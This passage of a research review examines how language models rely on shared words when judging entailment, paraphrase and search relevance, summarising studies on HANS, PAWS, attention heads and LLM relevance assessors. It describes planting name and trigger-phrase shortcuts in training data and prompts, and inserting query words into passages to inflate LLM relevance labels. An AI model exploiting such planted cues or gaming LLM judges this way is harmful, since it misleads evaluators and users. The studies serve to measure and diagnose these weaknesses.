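More training data improved every ordinary score and worsened every score on the counter-example tests. The fall on HANS looks small because the overall score combines two opposite changes. In the group with plain word overlap, accuracy rose to 100% on entailed pairs and fell below 10% on non-entailed ones. The untrained model was less biased but not good at the task. It got only about half of MNLI right, and its 62.6% on HANS is not far above the 50% it would get by always answering yes.

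Utama and colleagues describe the change as a kind of forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites knowledge from pretraining that had helped the model ignore word overlap. To test this, they added a penalty to the training loss that grows as the weights move away from their original values. With the penalty, the model scored 60.2 on HANS, 55.4 on the Scramble Test and 37.1 on PAWS after training on the same amount of data, and lost 0.5 to 1.6 points on the ordinary tests. The penalty recovered most of the drop on HANS but only about a third on the other two sets. They also varied the number of passes through the data, and concluded that the number of examples matters more than the number of training steps.

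Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, found an equally lopsided result with only 16 training examples per label. After training on MNLI, the model got 98.7% of the entailed HANS pairs right and 7.4% of the others. After training on SNLI, the figures were 91.3% and 31.7%, with large differences between runs. The model labelled both "The president was advised by the doctor" and "The president advised the doctor" as entailing "The doctor advised the president". Its attention weights, which govern how much information passes between words, hardly differed between these two pairs.

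Sixteen examples for each of three labels make 48 pairs. Since full-overlap pairs make up 0.6% of MNLI, a random sample of 48 would usually contain none. Even the largest samples that Utama and colleagues used, with 1,536 pairs, would contain about nine, and perhaps one of those would contradict the rule. RoBERTa is therefore very unlikely to have learned how to treat full-overlap pairs from examples of them. It may have learned the weaker pattern that entailed pairs tend to share more words, and extended it to pairs with full overlap. Pretraining may also have given it some preference for matching words, although the results without fine-tuning suggest that this preference was not strong by itself.

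These two studies are partly out of date, because people now usually ask a much larger, instruction-tuned model to judge pairs of texts, and later models do far better on HANS.

### Shared words inside current models

Rizwan and colleagues looked for the influence of shared words in the vectors that more recent models compute. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector using information from other tokens. At each layer, Rizwan and colleagues took one vector for the whole sentence, either the average of its tokens' vectors or the vector of its last token.

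Each test is a triplet made up of a sentence, called the anchor, a similarly worded distractor and a paraphrase.

| What the distractor changes | Anchor | Distractor | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swap places | A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake. | A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake. | The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon. |
| A relation | A motorcycle is parked inside of a building. | A motorcycle is parked outside of a building. | The building contains the parked motorcycle. |
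| An entity | Justin Fleming was originally from | Andrew Durante is originally from | Justin Fleming was native to |

The first two triplets come from SugarCrepe++, a set of 4,752 image captions with small changes to objects, attributes and relations. The third comes from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements whose distractors mostly name a different person or thing. Rizwan and colleagues used 5,000 of its items and combined their several paraphrases and distractors into 125,000 triplets.

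Let a, p and d be the vectors of the anchor, the paraphrase and the distractor at some layer, each scaled to length 1. A triplet counts as a success if

distance(a, p) < min{distance(a, d), distance(p, d)}

A layer's success rate is the share of triplets in which the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances were in random order, the success rate would be one third.

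The cupcake caption shows why early layers fail. The anchor and the distractor contain exactly the same words, so before the first layer mixes in context, their average word vectors are identical and the distance between them is zero. The paraphrase has some different words, so it must be farther from the anchor. Only processing that takes word order into account can move the distractor away from the anchor.

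The models separate paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in the later layers. With averaged vectors, the success rate often dips in the middle layers, then recovers and levels off in the upper ones. With the last token's vector, it stays flat or rises slowly over the same middle layers. Even in the later layers, many failures remain on SugarCrepe++, as they do in the models trained specifically to measure similarity.

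Up to about the middle of the network, the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 have nearly the same success rates. In later layers, the rate rises faster in the instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning therefore seems to leave the early layers mostly unchanged and improve the later ones, without removing the influence of shared words.

Rizwan and colleagues conclude that this influence forms mainly in pretraining. They argue that names and other conspicuous words help predict the next token, so a model learns to represent them strongly. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments don't test it, since all the models had finished pretraining before the study began.

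A low success rate may mean that the vectors represent the words too strongly or the meaning too weakly. To distinguish these causes, Rizwan and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier at each layer to recover a token's identity from its vector. The classifier did very well in the first layers and worst around the middle, where the overlap failures were most common. The middle layers also did relatively badly on several standard tests of meaning, such as classifying texts and retrieving relevant ones. A stronger representation of the exact words therefore can't by itself explain the low success rate in the middle layers. A weak representation of meaning seems to be at least part of the reason.

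These tests are only indirect evidence about yes-or-no answers, because the models received each sentence separately. A model that judges a pair has both texts in the same prompt and can compare them word by word. The tests also measured distances between vectors rather than answers, and the later layers may use information that an average over the tokens hides. Rizwan and colleagues describe some of their measurements as diagnostic, meaning that they indicate what information a vector contains but don't establish what causes the model's behaviour.

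Some software uses the similarity of vectors directly as its answer. BERTScore, a common measure for grading summaries, compares the vectors of the words in a candidate text with those in a reference. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write texts that reused many of the expected words but were not summaries. BERTScore rated these at least as high as the genuine summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to the text, made the same mistake in 20% of cases.

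The same researchers also edited a single fact in a model's weights, such as where someone comes from, and then asked the model about unrelated facts. Its top prediction changed for 56.6% of the unrelated prompts worded similarly to the edited fact and 49.3% of those worded differently. Shared words thus affect how far an edit spreads, although the difference is modest and the task is recalling facts, not judging pairs.

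### Where in a model a shortcut acts

To show that part of a model causes an answer, researchers have to change that part and see whether the answer changes. One method is activation patching, in which they run the model on two inputs that lead to different answers, then copy one component's output from the first run into the second. If the second answer moves towards the first, the component carries information that affects the answer. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Each layer has several, and a head's attention to a token is how much it moves from that token.

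In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a version of this method on a shortcut they had planted. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3% of the training reviews they inserted an actor's name, using one name only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. When they swapped the names in test reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54% on positive reviews containing the "negative" name, and from 70% to 33% on negative reviews containing the "positive" name.

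Models learned the shortcut even when it was sometimes wrong. When each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and one in five of those reviews had the opposite label, the wrong name still lowered accuracy by four points. For comparison, pairs with full overlap make up 0.6% of MNLI, and about one in nine of them has a label other than entailment. The tasks are too different to predict one result from the other, but a model could plausibly learn a shortcut from such a small share of the data.

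Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers, mainly one in the final layer. These heads give a planted name more attention than a random one, and their output pushes the model directly towards a label based on the name itself, before the model has taken account of the rest of the review. Disabling these heads reduced the average drop in accuracy from a wrong name from about 30 points to 6. The researchers note that other kinds of shortcut may work differently.

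A model can also start using a single word as a shortcut without any change to its weights. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) planted trigger words in the solved examples of a prompt and found that models used them as cues for the label, even when a trigger appeared in only one example. Larger models were more likely to use these cues.

Unlike an actor's name or a trigger word, word overlap depends on two texts. "Lawyer" is a shared word only if both texts contain it. A model that uses overlap therefore needs some component that matches words across the two texts, and the results for single words don't show how it would do this.

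The best-known components that match repeated words are induction heads. When a token appears again, an induction head attends to whatever followed it last time and makes the same thing more likely to come next. If a prompt contains "Acme kettle" and later "Acme" again, an induction head makes "kettle" more likely. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies how these heads form in a small model on a simplified task, and shows that the training time they need grows with the square of the input length.

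*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads may be the main source of models' ability to learn from their prompts. The heads form early in training, when that ability improves sharply, and removing them from small models greatly reduces the ability. The paper describes its evidence for large models as weaker.

Later work supports that caution. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled different heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, each given ten solved examples in its prompt. Function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate, mattered most. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random ones, as long as the leading function-vector heads stayed in place. The two types are related, since many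 function-vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training.

Induction heads could do the matching that an overlap rule requires. But their known effect is on next-word prediction, and none of these studies tested whether they make a model answer yes to a pair.

The closest causal evidence on matching between two texts comes from a search model. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) studies a small 12-layer network that takes in a query and a passage together and outputs a relevance score. BM25 is a standard keyword-search formula. It raises a passage's score for each query word the passage contains, adding more for rare words and less with each repetition.

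Lu and colleagues added one word to a passage and traced which attention heads changed its relevance score. For example, they added either "Quebec" (a repeated query word) or "Toronto" (a related word) to "Quebec is a small city in Canada". They found 13 "matching heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, that link each token strongly to copies of itself and weakly to similar words. Four heads near the end of the network then combine these matches, and several of them give more attention to rarer query words. When the researchers disabled the matching heads, the average score of the passages with a repeated query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4.

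A simple formula based on these matches and the rarity of the words reproduced the network's scores well, with a correlation of 0.82 on held-out data, compared with 0.42 for BM25. This shows that a neural network can compute something like word overlap between two texts and base its output on it. Because this overlap also includes related words, a measure that counts only identical words would underestimate such a model's reliance on matching. But this network was trained only to rank search results, where matching query words is a sensible strategy, and has not been through instruction tuning.

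Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, examined an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it whether a passage answers a query, using 100 queries, each with one relevant and one irrelevant passage. They then patched components from the run with the relevant passage into the run with the irrelevant one. Patching had the most effect at the query and passage tokens in the early layers, at the instruction tokens in the middle layers, and at the last token, where the answer forms, in the later layers.

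A few heads in the ninth to eleventh layers link the query to the passage, and word matching most likely happens there. Each has a small effect. On a scale where 0 leaves the "no" unchanged and 1 fully restores the "yes", the strongest scored about 0.1. Disabling the 20 most influential heads at the query's tokens lowered the model's F1 from 0.91 to 0.81. Disabling 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, chosen from all the stages, lowered it to 0.47, while disabling 80 random heads made no difference.

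These heads may respond to shared words, related meanings or both. Liu and colleagues took the irrelevant passages from the top results of a BM25 search, so those passages probably share words with the query too, but the experiment didn't hold the number of shared words constant. Isolating the effect of overlap would require patching between two equally irrelevant passages, only one of which contains the query's words.

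## What a few examples in the prompt do

The examples in a few-shot prompt don't change a model's weights, so they can't train an overlap rule into it the way MNLI did with BERT. But they can affect which rule the model applies to the next pair, and a few examples usually fit more than one rule.

### Examples that fit two rules

Suppose a user wants to know whether text B follows from text A. The user puts the first four pairs below in the prompt, along with their labels from the fifth column. The last two rows are new pairs for the model to judge.

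| | Text A | Text B | Overlap | Does B follow? | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | The nurse thanked the pilot and went home. | The nurse thanked the pilot. | 5/5 | Yes | Yes |
| Example 2 | Two boys are playing football in the park. | Two boys are playing football. | 5/5 | Yes | Yes |
| Example 3 | A woman is reading on a train. | My brother sold his car. | 0/5 | No | No |
| Example 4 | The shop closes at six. | Dogs need exercise. | 0/3 | No | No |
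| New pair | The actor was encouraged by the lawyer. | The actor encouraged the lawyer. | 5/5 | No | Yes |
| New pair | A couple sits in the grass. | People are outside. | 0/3 | Yes | No |

The intended rule and the overlap rule both give the right label for all four examples, but they disagree on both new pairs. Researchers call such examples underspecified, because they leave open which rule the user means. Other rules fit these four examples too, such as answering yes if both texts are about the same thing, or if they begin with the same word. If the prompt also included the pair about the actor and the lawyer, labeled "no", only the intended one of these rules would still fit.

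A user who picks examples at random will rarely include a pair with full word overlap but no entailment. Only about one MNLI training pair in 1,500 is of this kind. With eight random examples per prompt, about one prompt in 190 would include such a pair, and with three, about one in 500.

### Which rule a model follows

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested what models do with such prompts. Each prompt had 16 examples from MNLI. In eight of them, labeled 1, the premise entailed the hypothesis and contained all of its words. In the other eight, labeled 0, neither was true. The prompt had no instructions, so the model had to work out the task from the examples.

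The researchers then tested each model on 1,200 pairs for which the two rules give opposite answers. Half were high-overlap negatives, and half were entailed pairs whose hypothesis contained words that were not in the premise. A model guessing at random would agree with each rule half the time. Models tend to repeat the most common or most recent label in a prompt, so the researchers shuffled the examples and corrected for any general preference for one label.

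The study compared a base version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned successor. It also tested other features of the MNLI pairs and used BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table shows how often each model followed the alternative rule instead of the intended one.

| Alternative rule | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
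| MNLI: all the hypothesis's words are in the premise | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| MNLI: which of the two texts is shorter | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| MNLI: whether the hypothesis has a negation word | 41.9% | 34.7% |
| MNLI: government document or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| BoolQ: all the question's words are in the passage | 58.9% | 28.7% |

The base model favoured overlap on both datasets, while the instruction-tuned model favoured the intended rule. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have reduced the influence of overlap without eliminating it. But the two models had different pretraining data, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. Si and colleagues suggest that the tuning may have included similar tasks. A model that identifies the pairs as an NLI task can apply what it has already learned about NLI, even if the examples fit another rule equally well.

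The two rules disagree on every test pair, so any wrong answer about entailment counts as following overlap, whatever caused it. Overlap may therefore explain only part of the instruction-tuned model's 39.2%. Random guessing can't explain the base model's 69.5%, however, because it would give 50%.

Most real prompts also state the question, which makes the task much less ambiguous. These percentages therefore describe a preference under unusual conditions, not error rates in ordinary use.

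### Three examples compared with none

Yuan and colleagues tested prompts that do state the question, with and without examples. Their test collection, Shortcut Suite, has 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, 3,000 HANS pairs for each of the three forms of the overlap rule, and altered MNLI pairs for testing negation, position and style. The few-shot prompts added three random MNLI examples to the best zero-shot prompt.

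The next table converts their results to precision for the broadest form of the rule, in which the texts share words but not an unbroken run of them. Half the pairs are true, so precision is R/(R + F), where R is recall and F is the false-positive rate.

| Model | Recall, no examples | Recall, three examples | F, no examples | F, three examples | Precision, no examples | Precision, three examples |
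|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
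| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Adding a few examples to the prompt lowered precision for six of the eight models, though only slightly for GPT-4. The pattern is clearest in GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the examples led the model to accept 24 more of every 100 true pairs and 45 more of every 100 false ones.

Lower precision didn't always reduce overall accuracy. Mistral-7B and Gemini-Pro also accepted more false pairs, but the number of true pairs they accepted rose by more, so their accuracy on these pairs increased from about 75% to 85% and from about 90% to 94%, respectively. LLaMA2-Chat-7B answered yes less often with examples, which lowered its recall but raised its precision from 0.56 to 0.73.

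HANS pairs alone can't be used to distinguish reliance on word overlap from a general bias toward answering yes, but adding the ordinary MNLI pairs helps. Their three labels are equally common, so a model that always answered "entailment" would score 33.3%. ChatGLM3-6B scored 35.6% with examples, which suggests that it answered yes to almost everything. LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 57.8%, so it must have correctly rejected at least about a quarter of the ordinary pairs, even though it accepted 96% of the false pairs from HANS. Its errors fit reliance on overlap better than a general bias toward yes.

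The examples' labels may also have had an effect. Three examples can't be split evenly between yes and no, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test the words and the labels separately.

### Which examples the prompt contains

Yuan and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5-Turbo examples of the same kind as the test pairs. For the broadest form of the overlap rule, these were other HANS pairs of that form. With these examples, recall was 0.86 and the false-positive rate was 0.10, which gives a precision of 0.90. All three figures are better than with no examples.

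The paper concludes that these closer examples still did worse than none, but in its results accuracy fell only on false pairs of the two stricter forms. It fell from 58.3% to 56.3% when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words, and from 40.2% to 35.0% when that run is also a grammatical unit. Recall on the matching true pairs rose by 23 and 15 points. So for this model, the harm came from ordinary MNLI examples, not from examples in general. But the gain may not carry over to other text, because HANS pairs come from a small set of templates that the model could have recognised.

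*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* used deliberately misleading prompts. In the main experiments, the prompts had four examples, mostly of reviews labelled positive or negative. The researchers added a neutral word or a sentence such as "This is a shortcut" to the end of every example with one of the labels, then added the same text to the end of test reviews with the other label. Adding the sentence cut the accuracy of OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, from 96% to 62% on one set of film reviews. The added text had little effect when it was only in the examples or only in the test reviews, so the model must have linked it to the label.

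Like overlap in the four-example prompt above, these cues match the labels perfectly and have nothing to do with the task. But they occur within a single text rather than across two. The study left out NLI because models at the time did poorly on it with few-shot prompts, so it didn't measure whether models pick up overlap from examples in the same way.

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, studied a different problem with a similar name. Their "demonstration shortcut" is a model's reliance on associations it learned in pretraining for the words in the examples, instead of learning from the examples how texts relate to labels. They asked GPT-J, an open model, to sort news articles into four topics, using two sets of examples with the same labels in the same order. In one set, most of the articles not labeled as business still had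 something to do with business. The other set did the same with sport.

The model labelled an article about a video game "business" after the business set and "sports" after the sport set, when the right answer was "technology". The effect was modest across 100 test articles, with an average probability for "business" of 0.34 after the business set and 0.28 after the sport set. This shows that an equal number of examples for each label doesn't make a prompt neutral, although the effect isn't overlap reliance.

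### Eight examples and the stricter forms

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, tested ten models on HANS with eight MNLI examples in the prompt. They phrased each pair as a yes-or-no question ("Is it definitely true that ...?") and used 100 true and 100 false pairs for each form of the overlap rule. The table gives recall and the false-positive rate for seven of the models.

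| Model | Shared words only (recall / F) | Unbroken run (recall / F) | Grammatical unit (recall / F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 0.81 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.30 | 0.96 / 0.26 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.84 / 0.02 | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.64 / 0.12 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.96 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.94 / 0.06 | 1.00 / 0.52 | 0.98 / 0.51 |
| PaLM | 0.94 / 0.03 | 0.99 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.73 |
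| Flan-PaLM | 0.99 / 0.22 | 1.00 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.22 | 0.99 / 0.73 |

Most of these models rejected nearly all the false pairs in which the two sentences shared only words. They did much worse when the hypothesis appeared in the premise as an unbroken run of words or a complete clause. GPT-4 accepted about half of those false pairs, which gives a precision of about 0.66.

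The table also shows that instruction tuning had no consistent effect on the stricter forms in these tests. Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM, accepted more false pairs of every form than PaLM did. text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of OpenAI's code-davinci-002, accepted about half as many false pairs of the stricter forms as code-davinci-002 did, but missed about a third of the true ones. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained further with human feedback, accepted nearly all the true pairs but also many more of the false ones. So instruction tuning sometimes mainly changed how readily a model answered yes.

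Results for closely related models can also differ greatly between studies. With eight examples, the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 accepted 1% of the false pairs that only shared words. In Yuan and colleagues' test with three examples, the chat version accepted 96%. The two tests differed in the model's training, the number of examples, the wording and the set of possible answers, and neither study shows which of these caused the gap. A false-positive rate from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the same model's rate with another.

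### Do larger models rely on shortcuts more?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, both with no examples in the prompt and with a few. Their main evidence comes from three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat. The table gives the share of false HANS pairs that each size accepted.

| Form of the overlap rule | Examples | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words only | None | 60% | 58% | 59% |
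| Shared words only | Three | 25% | 52% | 96% |
| Unbroken run | None | 54% | 94% | 46% |
| Unbroken run | Three | 41% | 88% | 97% |
| Grammatical unit | None | 75% | 99% | 65% |
| Grammatical unit | Three | 67% | 88% | 98% |

With three examples in the prompt, the larger models did accept more false pairs in every group. With no examples, size made almost no difference for pairs that only shared words, and the largest model did best on the two stricter forms. In a published review of the paper, Lituiev (2025) called the claim "Not uniformly supported" and noted that the paper calculates no correlation between size and accuracy.

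Other models in the same paper don't follow the pattern either. In the newer LLaMA3 family, tested without examples, the 70B model accepted fewer false pairs than the 8B model when the two sentences only shared words (3% against 11%), but more when the hypothesis was a grammatical unit of the premise (89% against 60%). Mistral-7B has a tenth of the parameters of LLaMA2-Chat-70B but did far better on the simplest false pairs, with or without examples.

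*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* also reports that larger models are more vulnerable to planted cues. Its results for the OPT models, which range from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, support this only in part. The researchers tested two kinds of cue on four sets of reviews and social media posts. The largest model lost the most accuracy in six of these eight tests and the least in one. The three smaller models showed no steady trend. The paper also claims that larger models are more vulnerable in a second task, finding a film director's name or a departure date in a sentence, but there the 13B model lost less than the 1.3B model in all four tests.

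Mueller and colleagues found that size didn't explain the differences between their models. Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, accepted 97% of the false pairs in which the hypothesis was a grammatical unit, while CodeLlama, with 34 billion, accepted 45%. Jang and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that smaller models depend more on what they learned in pretraining and have more trouble learning a new rule from examples.

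These findings are compatible if larger models are generally influenced more by the examples in a prompt. This would help them when the examples convey the intended rule and hurt them when an unintended rule also fits the examples. It would also explain why LLaMA2-Chat shows a clear effect of size only when the prompt includes examples. But this remains a conjecture, because no study here varied size while holding training data and tuning constant across several model families.

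### Paraphrases and newer models

HANS sentences are short and artificial, while PAWS uses more natural text. Yuan and colleagues used PAWS to test reliance on word overlap in paraphrase identification, without examples in the prompt. All eight models did worse on it than on ordinary Quora question pairs. GPT-4 fell from 73.7% to 64.2%, GPT-3.5-Turbo from 81.2% to 74.3%, and Gemini-Pro from 75.9% to 47.4%. The three LLaMA2-Chat models scored between 49.5% and 52.0% on PAWS. The models also labelled more pairs as duplicates, as expected if they were relying on shared words.

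GPT-4's result is surprising because it had rejected every false HANS pair that only shared words. Some of its errors may come from an unclear standard for what counts as a duplicate, since it did worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo even on the ordinary Quora pairs. The labellers of those pairs marked "Why can't some people think for themselves?" and "Why don't people think for themselves?" as different questions, and a prompt without examples doesn't show how strict they were.

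*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) tested later models with eight examples in the prompt, taken from SNLI for the NLI tests and from Quora for the paraphrase tests. The table shows accuracy averaged over four random selections of examples and test pairs.

| Model | SNLI | HANS | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 88.1% | 83.7% | 65.2% |
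| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8% | 86.9% | 83.0% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2% | 73.1% | 81.1% | 58.1% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85.5% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 59.6% | 74.7% | 74.3% | 48.6% |

All five models scored 11 to 26 points lower on PAWS than on ordinary Quora pairs. On HANS, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came within three points of their SNLI scores, although HANS has only two labels, which makes guessing correctly easier. The paper doesn't report how the models did on these tests without examples in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the examples helped or hurt.

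Accuracy limits the possible values of precision and recall but doesn't determine them. Half of HANS pairs are entailments, so if GPT-4o's errors were all false positives, its precision would be about 0.81. If they were all missed entailments, its precision would be 1.

The limit for PAWS is tighter. Honda and Oka's test pairs are questions, which suggests that they come from the part of PAWS based on Quora. About 28% of the pairs in that test set are true. If their samples have the same mix, answering no every time would be right about 72% of the time, which is better than any of the five models. In 1,000 such pairs, 282 would be true and GPT-4o would make about 349 errors. If it found every true pair, all 349 errors would be false positives, and its precision would be 282/631, or about 0.45. Missing any true pairs would lower its precision further, so more than half of its yes answers would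 be wrong in either case.

A limited search in December 2026 found no HANS or PAWS scores for newer models. Today's leading models are far more capable than any in these tables, so they may make far fewer errors on such pairs. High scores on HANS would need to be checked with new pairs, because HANS has been public since 2019 and could be in a model's training data.

Researchers still test newer models on NLI. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) includes GPT-5 in a test on medical notes, and *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tests Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 on contracts. Neither test isolates high-overlap negatives, so the scores can't show how often these models wrongly accept a pair because its words match.

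## What happens in relevance labelling and matching tasks

HANS and PAWS contain many high-overlap negatives because they were designed to make an overlap rule fail. In practical labelling and matching tasks, the pairs come from a search engine, an archive of fact-checks or a shop's catalogue, and the false pairs may share many words or almost none. Studies of these tasks have found some models that accept far too many pairs and others that accept too few.

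### Labelling search results

Alaofi and colleagues gave nine models 4,222 pairs of a search query and a passage, with no examples in the prompt. Every passage was among the top ten results of at least one of seven search systems, two of which rank passages by the words they share with the query. Assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already labelled the passages, and 33% were relevant according to those labels.

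The study gives each model's precision and the share of passages it labelled relevant. Recall and the false-positive rate follow from these two numbers and the assessors' 33%:

recall = share labelled relevant × precision ÷ 0.33

false-positive rate = share labelled relevant × (1 − precision) ÷ 0.67

The table applies these formulas to the results for the shortest prompt, which explained the four-point scale and asked only for a number. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

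| Model | Labelled relevant | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 84% | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA3 70B | 63% | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Cohere's Command-R+ found almost every relevant passage but also labelled about three-quarters of the irrelevant ones as relevant. Its precision was 0.39, only slightly better than the 0.33 it would have got by labelling every passage relevant. The next three models showed the same pattern less strongly. GPT-4o, by contrast, labelled about as many passages relevant as the assessors had, and it missed a third of the relevant ones.

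The prompt also affected the balance between precision and recall. When the prompt required an explanation as well as a label, GPT-4 labelled only 31% of the passages relevant. Its precision rose from 0.56 to 0.68, but its recall fell from 0.90 to about 0.64.

Researchers often check such labels with Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two judges agree beyond chance. By this measure, LLaMA3 70B and GPT-4 agreed with the assessors about as well as human judges in earlier studies had agreed with each other. Yet roughly half of the passages these models labelled relevant were not relevant. Kappa combines false positives and false negatives in one number, so it doesn't show that most of the errors were false positives.

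### Did the query's words cause the errors?

Alaofi and colleagues read the disagreements and noticed that the wrongly accepted passages often contained the query's words without helping the searcher. They then measured what share of the query's words each passage contained. The table gives the averages for the same five models and the same prompt.

| Model | Relevant, accepted | Relevant, rejected | Not relevant, accepted | Not relevant, rejected |
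|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA3 70B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

All nine models tended to accept passages that contained more of the query's words, whether or not the passages were relevant. GPT-4o produced the fewest false positives, but these had the highest average word overlap with the query.

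Combining these averages with the error rates gives the average overlap for all relevant and all irrelevant passages. For GPT-4, the relevant passages average 0.90 × 0.74 + 0.10 × 0.67, or about 0.73. The irrelevant ones average 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.69, also about 0.73. So on average, relevant passages had no more overlap than irrelevant ones in this collection, probably because the search systems had already selected passages that share words with the query.

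The averages don't prove that shared words caused the false positives. About a third of the passages are on the topic but don't answer the query, so they have a score of 1 and count as not relevant. They probably contain more of the query's words than passages with a score of 0. A model that is merely lenient about what counts as an answer would accept the passages with a score of 1 first, so its false positives would have high overlap too.

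Alaofi and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they added the query's words to two kinds of passage themselves. The first kind was a meaningless string of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English, with one passage for each of 53 queries. The second kind was a real search result that both the assessors and the model had judged not relevant, with 50 for each combination of model and prompt. They inserted either the whole query at a random place in each passage or each query word separately at random places, and the correct label was always 0.

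GPT-4 gave about 26% of the random passages the highest score, "perfectly relevant", when the whole query was inserted and it was given the shortest of the three prompts. It made this error less often with the other two. Query words in random text hardly affected GPT-4o. Longer random passages led GPT-4 to make more errors, but length had no consistent effect on most models.

All the models were easier to mislead on the real search results. GPT-4 scored these passages above 0 more often than random ones, but the score was usually 1, so the inserted words would have caused few false positives of the kind in the first table. A score of 1 is also easier to defend for these passages, because they came from a search for the same query.

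This experiment is stronger evidence than the averages because the model had already rejected the same real passages without the added words, which shows that query words alone can raise a label. But the number of shared words doesn't fully describe the cue. The inserted query misled GPT-4 more often when it was intact than when its words were scattered, although the overlap is 1 in both cases. HANS results differ in a similar way between hypotheses that only share the premise's words and those that repeat an unbroken run of them.

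GPT-4o's success on random text also has limited meaning, because a model can reject nonsense without being any better at ignoring shared words in a readable passage. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, those with higher kappa were generally misled less, with a correlation of −0.68. The shortest prompt was an exception because it produced good agreement but left models much easier to mislead. Alaofi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which matching words influenced people's relevance judgements.

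### A conflicting result on whole documents

In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) reached a different conclusion about the cause. They used two test collections of Wikipedia articles, from 2009 and 2010, with 120 queries in total. People had highlighted the relevant text in each article, and articles with no highlights counted as not relevant. Three models read a query, a fuller description of what the searcher wanted and a whole article, then judged whether the article was relevant. The prompt for this task contained no examples.

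The researchers tested the models on all the relevant articles and a sample of the non-relevant ones. To choose the sample, they merged the rankings of more than a hundred search runs into one list for each query and took non-relevant articles from three parts of it. The table gives the results for the 2009 collection.

| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Others accepted, ranks 1–100 | Others accepted, ranks 400–500 | Others accepted, ranks 700–800 |
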